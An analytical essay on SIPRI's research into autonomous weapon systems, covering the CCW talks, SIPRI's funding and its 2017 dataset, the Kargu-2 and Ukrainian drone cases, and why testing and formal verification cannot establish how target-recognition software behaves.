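# SIPRI's research on military artificial intelligence and the limits of verifying autonomy

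## What SIPRI studies, and three meanings of verification

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. Journalists mostly know it for its figures on military spending, arms transfers and nuclear forces. Since the mid-2010s it has also studied autonomy in weapons, meaning the tasks a weapon carries out without a person directing it. Since 2013, diplomats have discussed whether to restrict weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and SIPRI writes much of its research on autonomy for them. Any such restriction raises the practical problem of whether anyone can check how autonomous a weapon is and how it will behave. Engineers, military lawyers and arms-control negotiators all call that check "verification", but they mean different things by it.

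The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that entered into force in 1983 and covers weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Each of its protocols covers a particular weapon or hazard, such as landmines or blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Since 2017 a group of governmental experts (GGE) has led the work on what the CCW calls lethal autonomous weapon systems. A growing number of states favour a two-tiered approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but the CCW has no such rule yet. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave the GGE two years to develop an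 instrument and left open whether it should be legally binding.

### Open sources and government money

SIPRI works from open sources and supplements them with interviews and workshops. For *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the institute's first large study of the subject, Boulanin and Verbruggen reviewed the civilian and military literature, interviewed experts, traced military research projects in China and the ten largest arms-producing countries, and built a dataset of existing military systems. For *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Goussac and Boulanin drew on public statements, policy documents, research literature, a closed workshop, and interviews with government officials and other specialists.

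Neither method includes test-firing a weapon or reading its software, so the evidence is better on what governments and manufacturers say a weapon can do than on what it does. Closed workshops bring in people who know more than they publish, but readers cannot trace what was said there to its source as they can with a published document. One workshop that SIPRI held in February 2025, on bias in military AI, included participants from governments, Palantir and OpenAI.

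Most of SIPRI's money comes from governments and foundations. The Swedish Parliament decided in 1966 to establish SIPRI, and the Swedish state still pays it an annual grant. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) puts that grant at 28.4 million Swedish kronor, about a quarter of the year's operating income of 112.6 million. Project funding provided another 78.9 million, or about 70 per cent. SIPRI says it accepts no funding from sources that seek to influence its results.

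The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the project behind the 2017 study. All four countries take part in the talks that the study's advice concerns, and they have become more prominent there since. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that a Dutch chair of the GGE introduced the draft text on which states have worked since 2024, and that Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were among 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. A Swiss ambassador presided over the November 2026 conference.

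Later work has similar backers. SIPRI launched Blanchard and Goussac's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) with the Netherlands and Switzerland in October 2025. Canada's defence department and the Dutch defence ministry paid for the procurement report, and the Canadian department then co-hosted a briefing on it for the GGE, according to the invitation from SIPRI (2026).

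None of this shows that a funder changed a finding, and Boulanin and Verbruggen state that the views in their study are theirs alone. But a funder can influence which questions researchers study without changing their answers. Governments that want the talks to make progress have an interest in paying for research that helps, while Russia and the United States, two of the more reluctant participants, paid for neither the 2017 study nor the procurement report. This is a reason to be more cautious about SIPRI's policy recommendations than about its descriptions of weapons, which other researchers can check against the same public record.

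SIPRI lists 23 publications on AI and related technologies between May 2019 and February 2026, many of them on nuclear weapons or civilian technology. On autonomy in conventional weapons, and counting the earlier work, the main ones are:

- 2016: working papers that prepared the mapping study.
- November 2017: the mapping study by Boulanin and Verbruggen.
- 2020: a joint report with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, on what human control requires in practice.
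- 2021 to 2023: legal studies of the limits that existing law sets on autonomous weapons and of who answers for violations.
- 2024: a report on the two-tiered approach to regulation.
- June 2025: a comparison of autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), software that uses AI to inform targeting decisions which a person formally takes.
- September 2025: Blanchard and Goussac on multilateral policy.
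- 2026: the procurement report (February), and the chapter by Bruun and colleagues in SIPRI's Yearbook, its annual survey of armaments and disarmament.

### What "autonomous" applies to

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. Experts disagree about when a machine has enough of this ability to be called autonomous, partly because they measure different things. Boulanin and Verbruggen follow the defence analyst Paul Scharre in separating three dimensions of autonomy.

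One way to classify autonomy is by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a person's input at some stage of the task. For a weapon, that usually means a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds alone while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine is running. Some systems move between these arrangements during a mission, which engineers call sliding autonomy.

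Another dimension is the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. Engineers often sort machines into three categories. Automatic machines step through fixed responses to sensor input, automated machines follow more elaborate rules, and autonomous machines choose among courses of action in conditions their designers did not fully foresee. The boundaries are contested, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that in practice it has been difficult to decide which category a given system belongs in.

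A weapon can also rank low on one dimension and high on the other. The study uses a landmine to illustrate the simplest kind of control system, a single rule under which the mine detonates if the weight on it falls within a set range. A landmine ranks at the bottom for sophistication. But once a soldier has armed and buried it, no human has any part in what it does, so it ranks among the most autonomous weapons when judged by human involvement.

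The last dimension, on which SIPRI built its study, is the function that the machine performs alone. Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that calling a whole system autonomous is imprecise, if not meaningless, because the nature of the task is what matters. For example, autonomous navigation may raise far fewer legal or ethical problems than autonomous targeting. The functional approach applies the other two dimensions to each function separately.

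A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area before it dives at a target. One such weapon might plot its own course and avoid obstacles without anyone steering. Its automatic target recognition (ATR), software that compares sensor data with target signatures, might mark possible military vehicles on an operator's screen, but the weapon cannot strike until the operator approves. The human is in the loop for the strike but only on the loop for navigation, or out of it if the radio link drops. A single autonomy grade for the whole weapon would not show whether a human must approve the strike, which is what most people want to know.

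Whether this munition counts as an autonomous weapon system (AWS) depends on the definition. A US Department of Defense directive of 2012 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The munition meets that definition only if someone switches off the approval step. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes such weapons as selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention, which gives the same result. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the term for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Signature-matching software falls far short of that standard, so the munition would probably not qualify with or without the approval step. Switzerland's working definition of 2016 covers weapons that replace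 a human even partly in tasks governed by the law of armed conflict. It could include the munition even when an operator approves every strike, since the ATR already does part of the target identification.

Bruun and colleagues give the common description of AWS as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States still dispute parts of this wording, which is much closer to the American and ICRC definitions than to the British one.

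The functional approach is in some tension with what the diplomats need. Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended in 2017 that the GGE discuss autonomy in weapon systems rather than autonomous weapons as a general category, and that it shift its focus from "full" autonomy to how autonomy changes human control. This seems right as a way of describing weapons. But a prohibition needs a boundary, and a list of functions with varying degrees of human involvement does not by itself supply one. Somebody has to decide which function, with how little human involvement, makes a weapon prohibited. Whoever then checks compliance must examine that function under the conditions in which soldiers use the weapon.

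### Who checks, what they check, and with what access

Much of the checking concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to confirm that a target is military, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

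How these rules apply depends heavily on circumstances. An ATR system identifies an army truck as the same object in an empty field and beside a crowded market, but attacking it may be proportionate in the field and disproportionate beside the market. The GGE's members have agreed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that responsibility for using them stays with people, because states cannot transfer accountability to a machine.

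Against that background, the three kinds of verification differ as follows.

| | Who checks | What they check | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical verification | The developer's engineers, and sometimes the military buyer's | Whether the system meets its specification | Potentially all of it: code, design documents, test data, the weapon itself |
| Weapon review | The state that is developing or acquiring the weapon, usually through its military lawyers | Whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances | The state's own files and trials, and whatever the supplier discloses |
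| Treaty verification | Other states, or an inspectorate that acts for them | Whether a state keeps an agreed limit | What the inspected state permits, plus what outsiders can observe |

Engineers pair technical verification with validation, which checks whether the specified system suits its purpose and is free of unwanted behaviour. The distinction matters because a product that meets a flawed specification still passes verification. Buyers also do not automatically have the same access to a system as its developer. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that procurement authorities need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and they name commercial sensitivities, the opacity of some AI systems and a shortage of technical literacy among the obstacles.

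Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires each party to carry out a weapon review of its own weapons, but not to publish the result. Treaty verification does not currently exist for autonomous weapons, because the CCW sets no specific limit on them that one state could check another against. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended only that states look for ways to monitor, and potentially control, lethal uses of autonomy without inhibiting civilian innovation.

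The loitering munition can pass one of these checks while the others remain unresolved. Suppose its specification requires an approval signal from the operator before the warhead can arm. The code for this is short, and the developer's engineers prove that no path through it arms the warhead unless the signal has arrived, which completes technical verification of that requirement.

Military lawyers then look at how a crew would use the weapon. In trials the operator sees a grainy picture and has four seconds to decide, which is too little time to tell an ambulance from an armoured personnel carrier. The signal arrives before every strike, as the specification requires, but a crew that attacks on this basis may still breach the rules of distinction and precaution. The engineers made no mistake, since their task did not include assessing the picture or the time allowed. The lawyers might clear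 the munition on condition that crews use it only against warships in waters closed to civilian traffic and have longer to decide.

Suppose a treaty forbids weapons that can strike without human approval, and inspectors from a rival state examine the munition. The airframe, sensor and warhead are the same whether the approval step is on or off. The engineers' proof would help only if the inspectors could read the code and knew that the munitions in the field run the same version. The owner has good reason to withhold the code, because an adversary might use it to jam or deceive the weapon. Goussac and Boulanin point out that militaries can acquire AI capabilities as upgrades to systems they already own, so the owner could remove the approval step after the inspection without changing the hardware. The lawyers' clearance would not reassure the inspectors much either, because it records a government's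 judgment of its own weapon, under conditions of use that the government can later relax.

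## What open-source surveys of weapons can show

Outsiders who cannot read a weapon's code have to rely on published information about it. SIPRI's main systematic attempt to collect such information is the dataset behind its 2017 mapping study. Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for military systems with autonomous functions in twelve arms-producing countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Russia, China, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea. By April 2017 they had recorded 381 systems, including 175 that were armed, 195 that were unarmed and 11 that they could not classify as either.

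The study's sources included industry guides, newspapers, company websites, press releases, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. The researchers aimed for at least three independent sources on each system, but for many systems they struggled to find or verify the details, so they graded the reliability of each entry with a colour code. In the appendix, one star marks conflicting information and two stars mark a lack of sources. Readers can consider an entry without a star reasonably trustworthy.

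Three sources may be a weaker safeguard than they seem. If a newspaper and a defence magazine both repeat a manufacturer's press release, the information in all three comes from the manufacturer. This is a particular problem for autonomy, because a journalist can photograph a gun turret but usually has to ask the company what its software does.

The dataset also counts models, not individual weapons. The Skyguard air-defence gun, with 35 user countries, counts once, and so does a cancelled American project with no users. Boulanin and Verbruggen say their mapping is not comprehensive, so percentages taken from it describe the systems they collected, not the world's arsenals.

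Boulanin and Verbruggen left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because mapping them would have required a separate study. They also doubted that most of these count as autonomous weapons, since a person normally assigns the target before launch. But they describe at least one exception that was already in service, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. Its operator can assign a search area and a type of target instead of a particular vehicle. The missile then looks for armoured vehicles by radar, and nobody has to approve its choice. This is close to the common definition of an autonomous weapon system, yet the count excludes Brimstone. The missile is also hard to reconcile with the study's executive summary, which describes loitering weapons as the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously. For guided munitions, they refer readers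 to a survey that Heather Roff published at Arizona State University in 2016.

### The 154 systems with autonomous targeting

Boulanin and Verbruggen found that at least 154 of the 381 systems used autonomy for some part of targeting. These ranged from software that only tracks an object to weapons that can complete an attack.

| Number of systems | What the survey established |
|---|---|
| 50 | Software helps to find, track or select targets, and a human decides whether to engage |
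| 49 | The system can engage targets without an operator's direct involvement |
| 31 | Software helps an operator, but it is unclear whether the system can also engage alone |
| 24 | Software finds targets for others to attack; 23 of the systems are unarmed and the status of one is unknown |

Excluding the last 24 leaves 130 armed systems. At least 49 of them (38 per cent) could engage targets alone, and at most 80 (62 per cent) could, if all 31 unclear systems turned out to have the ability. SIPRI does not publish this range, which is calculated from its figures and assumes that the survey sorted the other systems correctly. The range is so wide because the survey does not establish whether each of the 31 systems can fire on what its software has found without an operator's approval.

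In footnote 17, Boulanin and Verbruggen write that they could not determine from open sources whether the target recognition was coupled to automated fire control, which would let the systems attack without an operator's direct approval. The footnote mark is in the sentence about the 49 systems, but the wording fits the 31 unclear systems, introduced one sentence earlier, much better. If the footnote applied to the 49, even that lower figure would be doubtful, because the study would be withdrawing its claim that those systems can attack without such approval.

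The appendix supports this reading. Its tables of weapons with autonomous engagement contain 19 air defence systems, 17 systems that protect armoured vehicles, 3 robotic sentry guns and 9 loitering weapons. Another table adds one experimental combat aircraft, the British Taranis, which brings the total to 49. Listing 49 systems under that description would make little sense if the ability could not be established for any of them, so the footnote mark is most likely in the wrong place. If it did belong to the 49, the range would run from 0 to 80.

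The appendix has no equivalent tables for the 50 systems that leave the decision to a human or for the 31 unclear ones. Other researchers therefore cannot use it to investigate the unclear cases individually, although these are the cases where more research would help most.

Some of the 49 weapons were not available to soldiers in 2017. According to the appendix, 14 had no user, including five loitering weapons that their developers had cancelled. Two of the three sentry guns may not belong in the count either. The main text reports that Samsung's SGR-A1 and the Israeli Sentry Tech only alert an operator, who then takes control of the gun. But the appendix lists both among the weapons with autonomous engagement, without the star that marks conflicting information. If the main text is right, the range should start at 47.

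### Defensive weapons and four Israeli drones

Of the 49 systems, 36 defend against incoming threats. Air defence systems shoot at aircraft, missiles and rockets, and active protection systems shoot at anti-tank weapons fired at a tank. Their target recognition is fairly simple. The American Phalanx gun, which protects ships, uses radar to measure an object's path and speed. It engages only objects that are heading for the ship within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust.

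Engineers built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems in 2017, and that 63 had deployed more than one type. This count does not show that all 89 countries had weapons that fire without approval, because the accompanying map also covers "semi-automatic" systems, and many air defence systems have a mode in which an operator must approve every launch.

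There is much less doubt about active protection systems, because a human would be too slow. To stop a missile fired from ten metres away, such a system has to react in about half a millisecond. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that all 17 models in their dataset detect, select and engage projectiles without human authorisation. Israel used one of them, Trophy, on its tanks in Gaza in 2014. Autonomous engagement had therefore already occurred in combat three years before the study, which is clear even without seeing the software. The targets were projectiles rather than people, which helps explain why few states object to these systems.

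Offensive weapons with the same independence were rare. The dataset contained four operational loitering weapons that could find, track and attack targets on their own after launch, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had started similar projects but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

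The Harpy attacks radar installations. Its crew programs a search area before launch. Once there, the Harpy looks for radar signals and dives at a source that matches its instructions. It has no mode in which an operator approves the attack, so proof that a Harpy had found and struck a radar would also prove autonomous use.

The other three models can operate autonomously or with a human in the loop, which makes their use much harder to interpret. Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit six Armenian targets, including artillery, air defence systems and a bus full of volunteers. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing an Azerbaijani defence news site, write that the operators reportedly kept a human in the loop. The attack on the bus lends this some support, because the Harop's autonomous mode seems to have been for attacking air defences by homing in on their radar signals,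 and a bus does not emit any. But the Harop could have hit the air defence systems in either mode, so for those strikes the news report is the only evidence of human control.

### Why the firing mode leaves no trace

South Korea's Super aEgis II, the third sentry gun in the dataset, shows how little two modes of a weapon can differ. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed the gun to detect a person, issue a spoken warning and fire, all without an operator. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the in-the-loop mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

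As with the loitering munition described earlier, the hardware is the same in every mode. A photograph of the turret shows what it can carry and which way it can turn, but not which mode its owner has selected. Evidence from after a shooting reveals little more, since a bullet does the same damage whether or not someone typed a password before it was fired. Even a working radio link doesn't show whether an operator is approving each shot or only watching.

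A record from inside the system, such as a log of the operator's commands, would settle the matter, but the owner keeps that record. DODAAM says all current users have chosen the mode that requires a password. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this claim to the company, citing a 2015 BBC article. The claim may well be true, but it describes a setting that an owner can change.

The number of "autonomous" weapons in a survey is a limited guide to how many are used autonomously. An active protection system or a Harpy that can engage targets alone more or less always does so in practice, but the same ability in a Harop, a Super aEgis II or an air defence system with several modes shows only that autonomous use is possible.

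### What has changed since 2017

SIPRI does not appear to have published an update to the dataset, so the figures above are more than nine years old. When SIPRI announced the study, Verbruggen argued that humans still had to make the final targeting decisions on the battlefield because of the technology's limits. At the time, developers used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments. A new count would need to establish, among other things, how far that has changed, which would be hard to do from open sources.

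The closest thing to an updated open-source survey is much smaller. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, Kayser (2021) described ten weapons for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He used company websites and military media, and picked examples that illustrate trends, so the survey cannot show how common such weapons are. It does show a wider range of producers than before, with more companies from China, Russia, Turkey and eastern Europe. Weapons could also cover larger areas for longer, and manufacturers were working on drones that operate in groups.

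Kayser points out that some companies use "autonomous" as a selling point, while others stress human decisions because they know the subject is controversial. The same problem applies to SIPRI's dataset. A researcher cannot correct for it by assuming that all manufacturers exaggerate, because some have a reason to understate what their products do.

Two of Kayser's examples show that published descriptions can leave a weapon's autonomy unclear. Israel Aerospace Industries says that an operator of its Mini Harpy, a loitering munition from 2019, can stop an attack up to the last moment. The company also advertises "fully autonomous" operation as an option. Kayser thinks this most likely means attacking without human approval, but notes that it is unclear. The Chinese company Ziyan makes an armed helicopter drone, the Blowfish, that reportedly engages its target autonomously once it has received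 an order to attack. The published descriptions do not make clear whether the order names a particular vehicle, in which case a human has selected the target, or only an area to clear, in which case the drone selects it.

SIPRI now makes a much stronger claim about use. In the summary of its 2026 Yearbook, it writes that autonomous weapon systems, AI-assisted targeting and drone swarms are "now being routinely used in armed conflicts" (SIPRI, 2026), but it does not name a weapon or an incident there to support this. It also refers to a "push towards fully autonomous lethal UAV systems", which suggests that the shift to full autonomy is still under way for drones.

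Both statements can be true if the first uses the broad definition, which includes active protection systems and some air defences. Routine use in that sense is not new. If the first statement means that weapons now regularly choose and attack vehicles or people with no human decision, it needs evidence that the summary does not provide. The two best-known cases that might provide it come from Libya and Ukraine.

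### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there, reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had attacked Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops and their convoys, and that the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many news outlets took this to be the first known case of an autonomous drone attacking people.

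The panel's text supports less than that. The panel documents that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and describes it as capable of operating autonomously. But the sentence about the attacks covers several types of drone and loitering munition, and it does not identify a particular strike that a Kargu-2 carried out on its own. The panel also does not state that an autonomous Kargu-2 killed anyone, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had selected. For the reasons given above, it could not have learned the mode from wreckage.

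The manufacturer's account does not settle the question either. STM had advertised the Kargu-2's autonomous features, but after the UN report its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Such a shift is what one would expect given Kayser's warning about marketing. The public evidence shows at most that a drone with a claimed autonomous mode was present in a war. Its autonomous use against people is possible but unproven.

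### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

There is good evidence from Ukraine of autonomy in the last part of a drone's flight. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching the video from its camera. Close to the target, jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link, and the drone misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone into the target, even if the pilot loses contact.

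Both sides in the war in Ukraine have a strong reason to use autonomous navigation. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that it could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. She also wrote that Ukraine was working towards full autonomy but had not yet fielded it.

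A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon system by the common definition, because a human has selected the target. The human may be unable to call off the attack in the last few seconds, but the same is true of someone who has fired an ordinary guided missile.

In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout drone said the drone had already carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. The developer is well placed to know this but also has a commercial interest in making the claim, and outsiders have not been able to confirm it. A drone that locks onto a tank after a pilot has marked it can use the same camera and processor as one that selects the tank on its own. In a video of such an attack, a viewer may see a box appear around the tank without being able to tell whether the pilot or the software put it there.

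Autonomy is hard to verify even in well-publicized attacks. The Yearbook summary describes Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with more than 100 smuggled drones on 1 June 2025. According to SIPRI, the attack reportedly damaged 41 Russian aircraft. Analysts can check a figure like that against satellite images, which show burnt-out bombers, but they have no comparable way to check whether a person or software was steering each drone when it hit.

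## What engineering tests can prove

Unlike outside researchers, a developer's engineers can read the code, check which firing mode is on and run the weapon on a test range. Predicting how the weapon will behave in untested conditions is much harder. Boulanin and Verbruggen argued in 2017 that this difficulty was holding back autonomy in weapons, because militaries rely on such checks to decide whether a new weapon is safe and consistent enough to use.

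Engineers can check a system against its specification with formal methods or with testing. In formal methods, they describe the system and a required property mathematically, then look for a proof that the property holds in every case. The proof applies to the real weapon only if the description matches it. Testing can use the real weapon, but engineers run the system on only a sample of cases, in the field or in a simulator, and infer how it will behave in the rest. Boulanin and Verbruggen regard the two methods as complementary and call the evidence from testing a "weak proof".

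The approval step of the loitering munition described earlier suits a formal proof, because the signal has either arrived or not. The requirement that the munition attack only tanks is much harder to prove. Engineers would need a mathematical account of what makes a pattern of pixels a tank, from every angle and distance and even when the tank is half hidden behind a wall, and nobody has one. Even when engineers can state a property mathematically, proving it takes more time and computing power as the system becomes more complex.

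### Too many cases to check

Testing every case would remove the uncertainty, but the number of cases grows too fast. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this the state-space explosion problem. A more autonomous system usually reacts to more features of its surroundings and has more options, and each added feature or option multiplies the number of combinations.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 conditions affect a weapon's behaviour, such as the light, the rain, the angle of the target and the number of vehicles nearby, and that each can take five values. That gives 5 to the power of 20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator running a million per second would need about three years to test them all, and field trials at one per minute would take about 180 million years. A twenty-first condition would multiply both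 times by five. The example also leaves out changes in conditions during a flight.

Instead of trying every combination, engineers can choose tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which takes fewer than a hundred tests in this example. These tests should expose any failure caused by two conditions together, but they can easily miss one that happens only with low sun, a wet road and a camouflage net. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that there will always be such "corner cases", and that the challenge is to choose a representative and realistic set of scenarios. That choice depends on what the testers expect a war to look like, which they cannot learn from the software.

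### What a clean test record is worth

Statistics can show how much a set of successful trials proves. The numbers here are again illustrative and not SIPRI's. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

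Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on what counts as a trial. If it means one false alarm per 1,000 harmless objects examined, a munition that examines 5,000 such objects during a flight could mistake about five of them for targets.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, so 3,000 frames from one video of one tank provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate encounters. The bound holds only for conditions like those in the tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian example, a neural network for recognising traffic signs. Developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They trained this one on German signs, and it classified about 96 per cent of German test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 88 per cent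 on Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent on Chinese signs, even though the developers had removed the types of sign that have no German equivalent. Traffic signs are an easy case, since governments design them to be recognisable.

### Why target recognition is hard to test

Automatic target recognition (ATR) dates from the 1970s, and the systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed still relied on stored signatures. Tank signatures are mostly based on shape and height, although armies design tanks to be hard to recognise. The software identifies submarines by sound.

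Developers have to decide how close a match must be. If the threshold is too strict, the software misses tanks that are partly hidden, and if it is too loose, the software marks tractors as tanks. A well-chosen threshold can work reliably in good weather and against an empty background. Rain, fog and dust blur what the sensor receives, and buildings, wrecks and rocks add shapes that resemble part of a signature. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing a 2011 review by J. Ratches, report that false detections increase significantly when the weather worsens or the background becomes cluttered. A detection rate measured on a clear day in the desert is therefore a poor predictor of performance in a town in winter.

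More data would help, but data on targets are scarce. Developers need images or radar returns of each type of target against different backgrounds and in different weather, plus separate examples for testing that they have not used in training. An army has far fewer chances to photograph an enemy's newest tank than its own tanks. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that data on people as targets are especially hard to find. Governments also classify many of these datasets, so officials, companies and university researchers who work on ATR cannot freely share them.

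With machine learning, developers no longer have to write each signature by hand, because the training process finds patterns in labelled examples, but those patterns may not be ones a human would use. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the software labelled it a library. In another, software identified objects with more than 99 per cent confidence in images that meant nothing to people. Testers who pick cases that look difficult to a human may therefore miss cases where the software fails.

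### Frozen and continuing learning

When the learning takes place also matters. In offline learning, developers train the software before deployment and then freeze it, so soldiers use the same version that developers test. Engineers can test that version as often as they like, and the results will remain valid for it. The "black box" problem remains, because engineers can observe the system's inputs and outputs but struggle to explain the steps between. They therefore also struggle to predict how the system will respond to an input unlike its training examples.

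In online learning, software continues to adjust itself during use. Each adjustment partly reprograms the system, so earlier test results describe an older version of the software. Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that engineers would have to retest such a system each time it learned something, and that no reliable method for doing so existed in 2017. Two copies of the same munition could also learn different things in different places, and an enemy who understood the process might train them to behave wrongly.

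The distinction is less clear in practice, because militaries soon update frozen software. A developer might retrain a network every few months on new images and send out the result. An update that improves its recognition of tanks in snow can make it worse at recognising trucks in sand, since the same parameters serve both tasks. By the arithmetic above, an army that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each version, without relying on earlier results, needs another 3,000 failure-free trials after every update. Freezing the software between updates at least lets the army finish those trials before soldiers receive the new version.

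### Official guidance since 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen thought it unlikely that militaries would soon deploy weapons with machine learning unless engineers solved some of these problems. The US Department of Defense has since issued official test procedures. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since 9 December 2024, sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Guidebooks for tests during development followed in February and September 2025, and both cover machine learning. These documents show that the Pentagon expects its test teams to deal with weapons that use machine learning, but not which of these weapons are in service.

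The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) largely confirms SIPRI's diagnosis. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and the opacity of some models. Computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no straightforward meaning that a tester could check. Systems also change quickly during development. Together, these problems make it hard to generalise from particular test results.

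The Department of Defense makes an exception for older AI that follows rules written by programmers. It sees "nothing new or special" in such software from a tester's point of view, since standard methods apply. Autonomous systems therefore differ in how hard they are to test. A few written rules that check whether a missile's speed falls within a set range are much easier to examine than a trained image classifier, even if both can trigger a weapon without a human.

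For systems that test teams cannot check exhaustively, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Three of its methods show how the approach differs from looking for a single proof:

- **Runtime assurance** adds a monitor that watches the system while it operates. If the complicated software is about to cross a safety limit, the monitor switches to a simpler backup or stops the action.
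- **An assurance case** is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with test results and analyses as evidence for each step.
- **Task-based certification** approves a system for particular tasks instead of giving it general approval.

None of these methods makes a trained network predictable. The Department of Defense warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It also lists systems that learn in use among the remaining challenges, and says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. If the requirement is only that a drone should "avoid civilian vehicles where possible", a test team cannot tell whether the drone has passed.

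### Proofs about neural networks

Formal methods have also advanced since 2017, and researchers can now prove some properties of neural networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition that has compared tools for this every year since 2020. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, though one team withdrew, and the organisers scored the tools on 25 sets of problems.

One set deals with ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Because these are physical quantities, engineers can write useful requirements in mathematical form, for example that the network never gives the all-clear when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the problems took from seconds to days,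 and some runs never finished. In 2025 each tool had just under two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many. That is within the range the Pentagon gives for computer vision. But a network's inclusion on the problem list shows only that the tools could attempt to verify it, and a tool can run out of time. Kaulen and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

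A successful proof would also establish only a narrow fact about an image classifier. The tools usually start from one image and check whether any alteration to the pixels within a small limit would change the label. A proof rules out the lion-and-library kind of error for that image and that limit. It does not show that the original label was right, or that the network would recognise the same object from behind or in fog. Some of the problems involve more realistic changes, such as small camera movements, but these also start from particular scenes.

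The competition's closest equivalent to target recognition is an object detector. To make it easier to verify, its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. A weapon's sensor would normally produce far larger images. The applications that the organisers list include no weapons.

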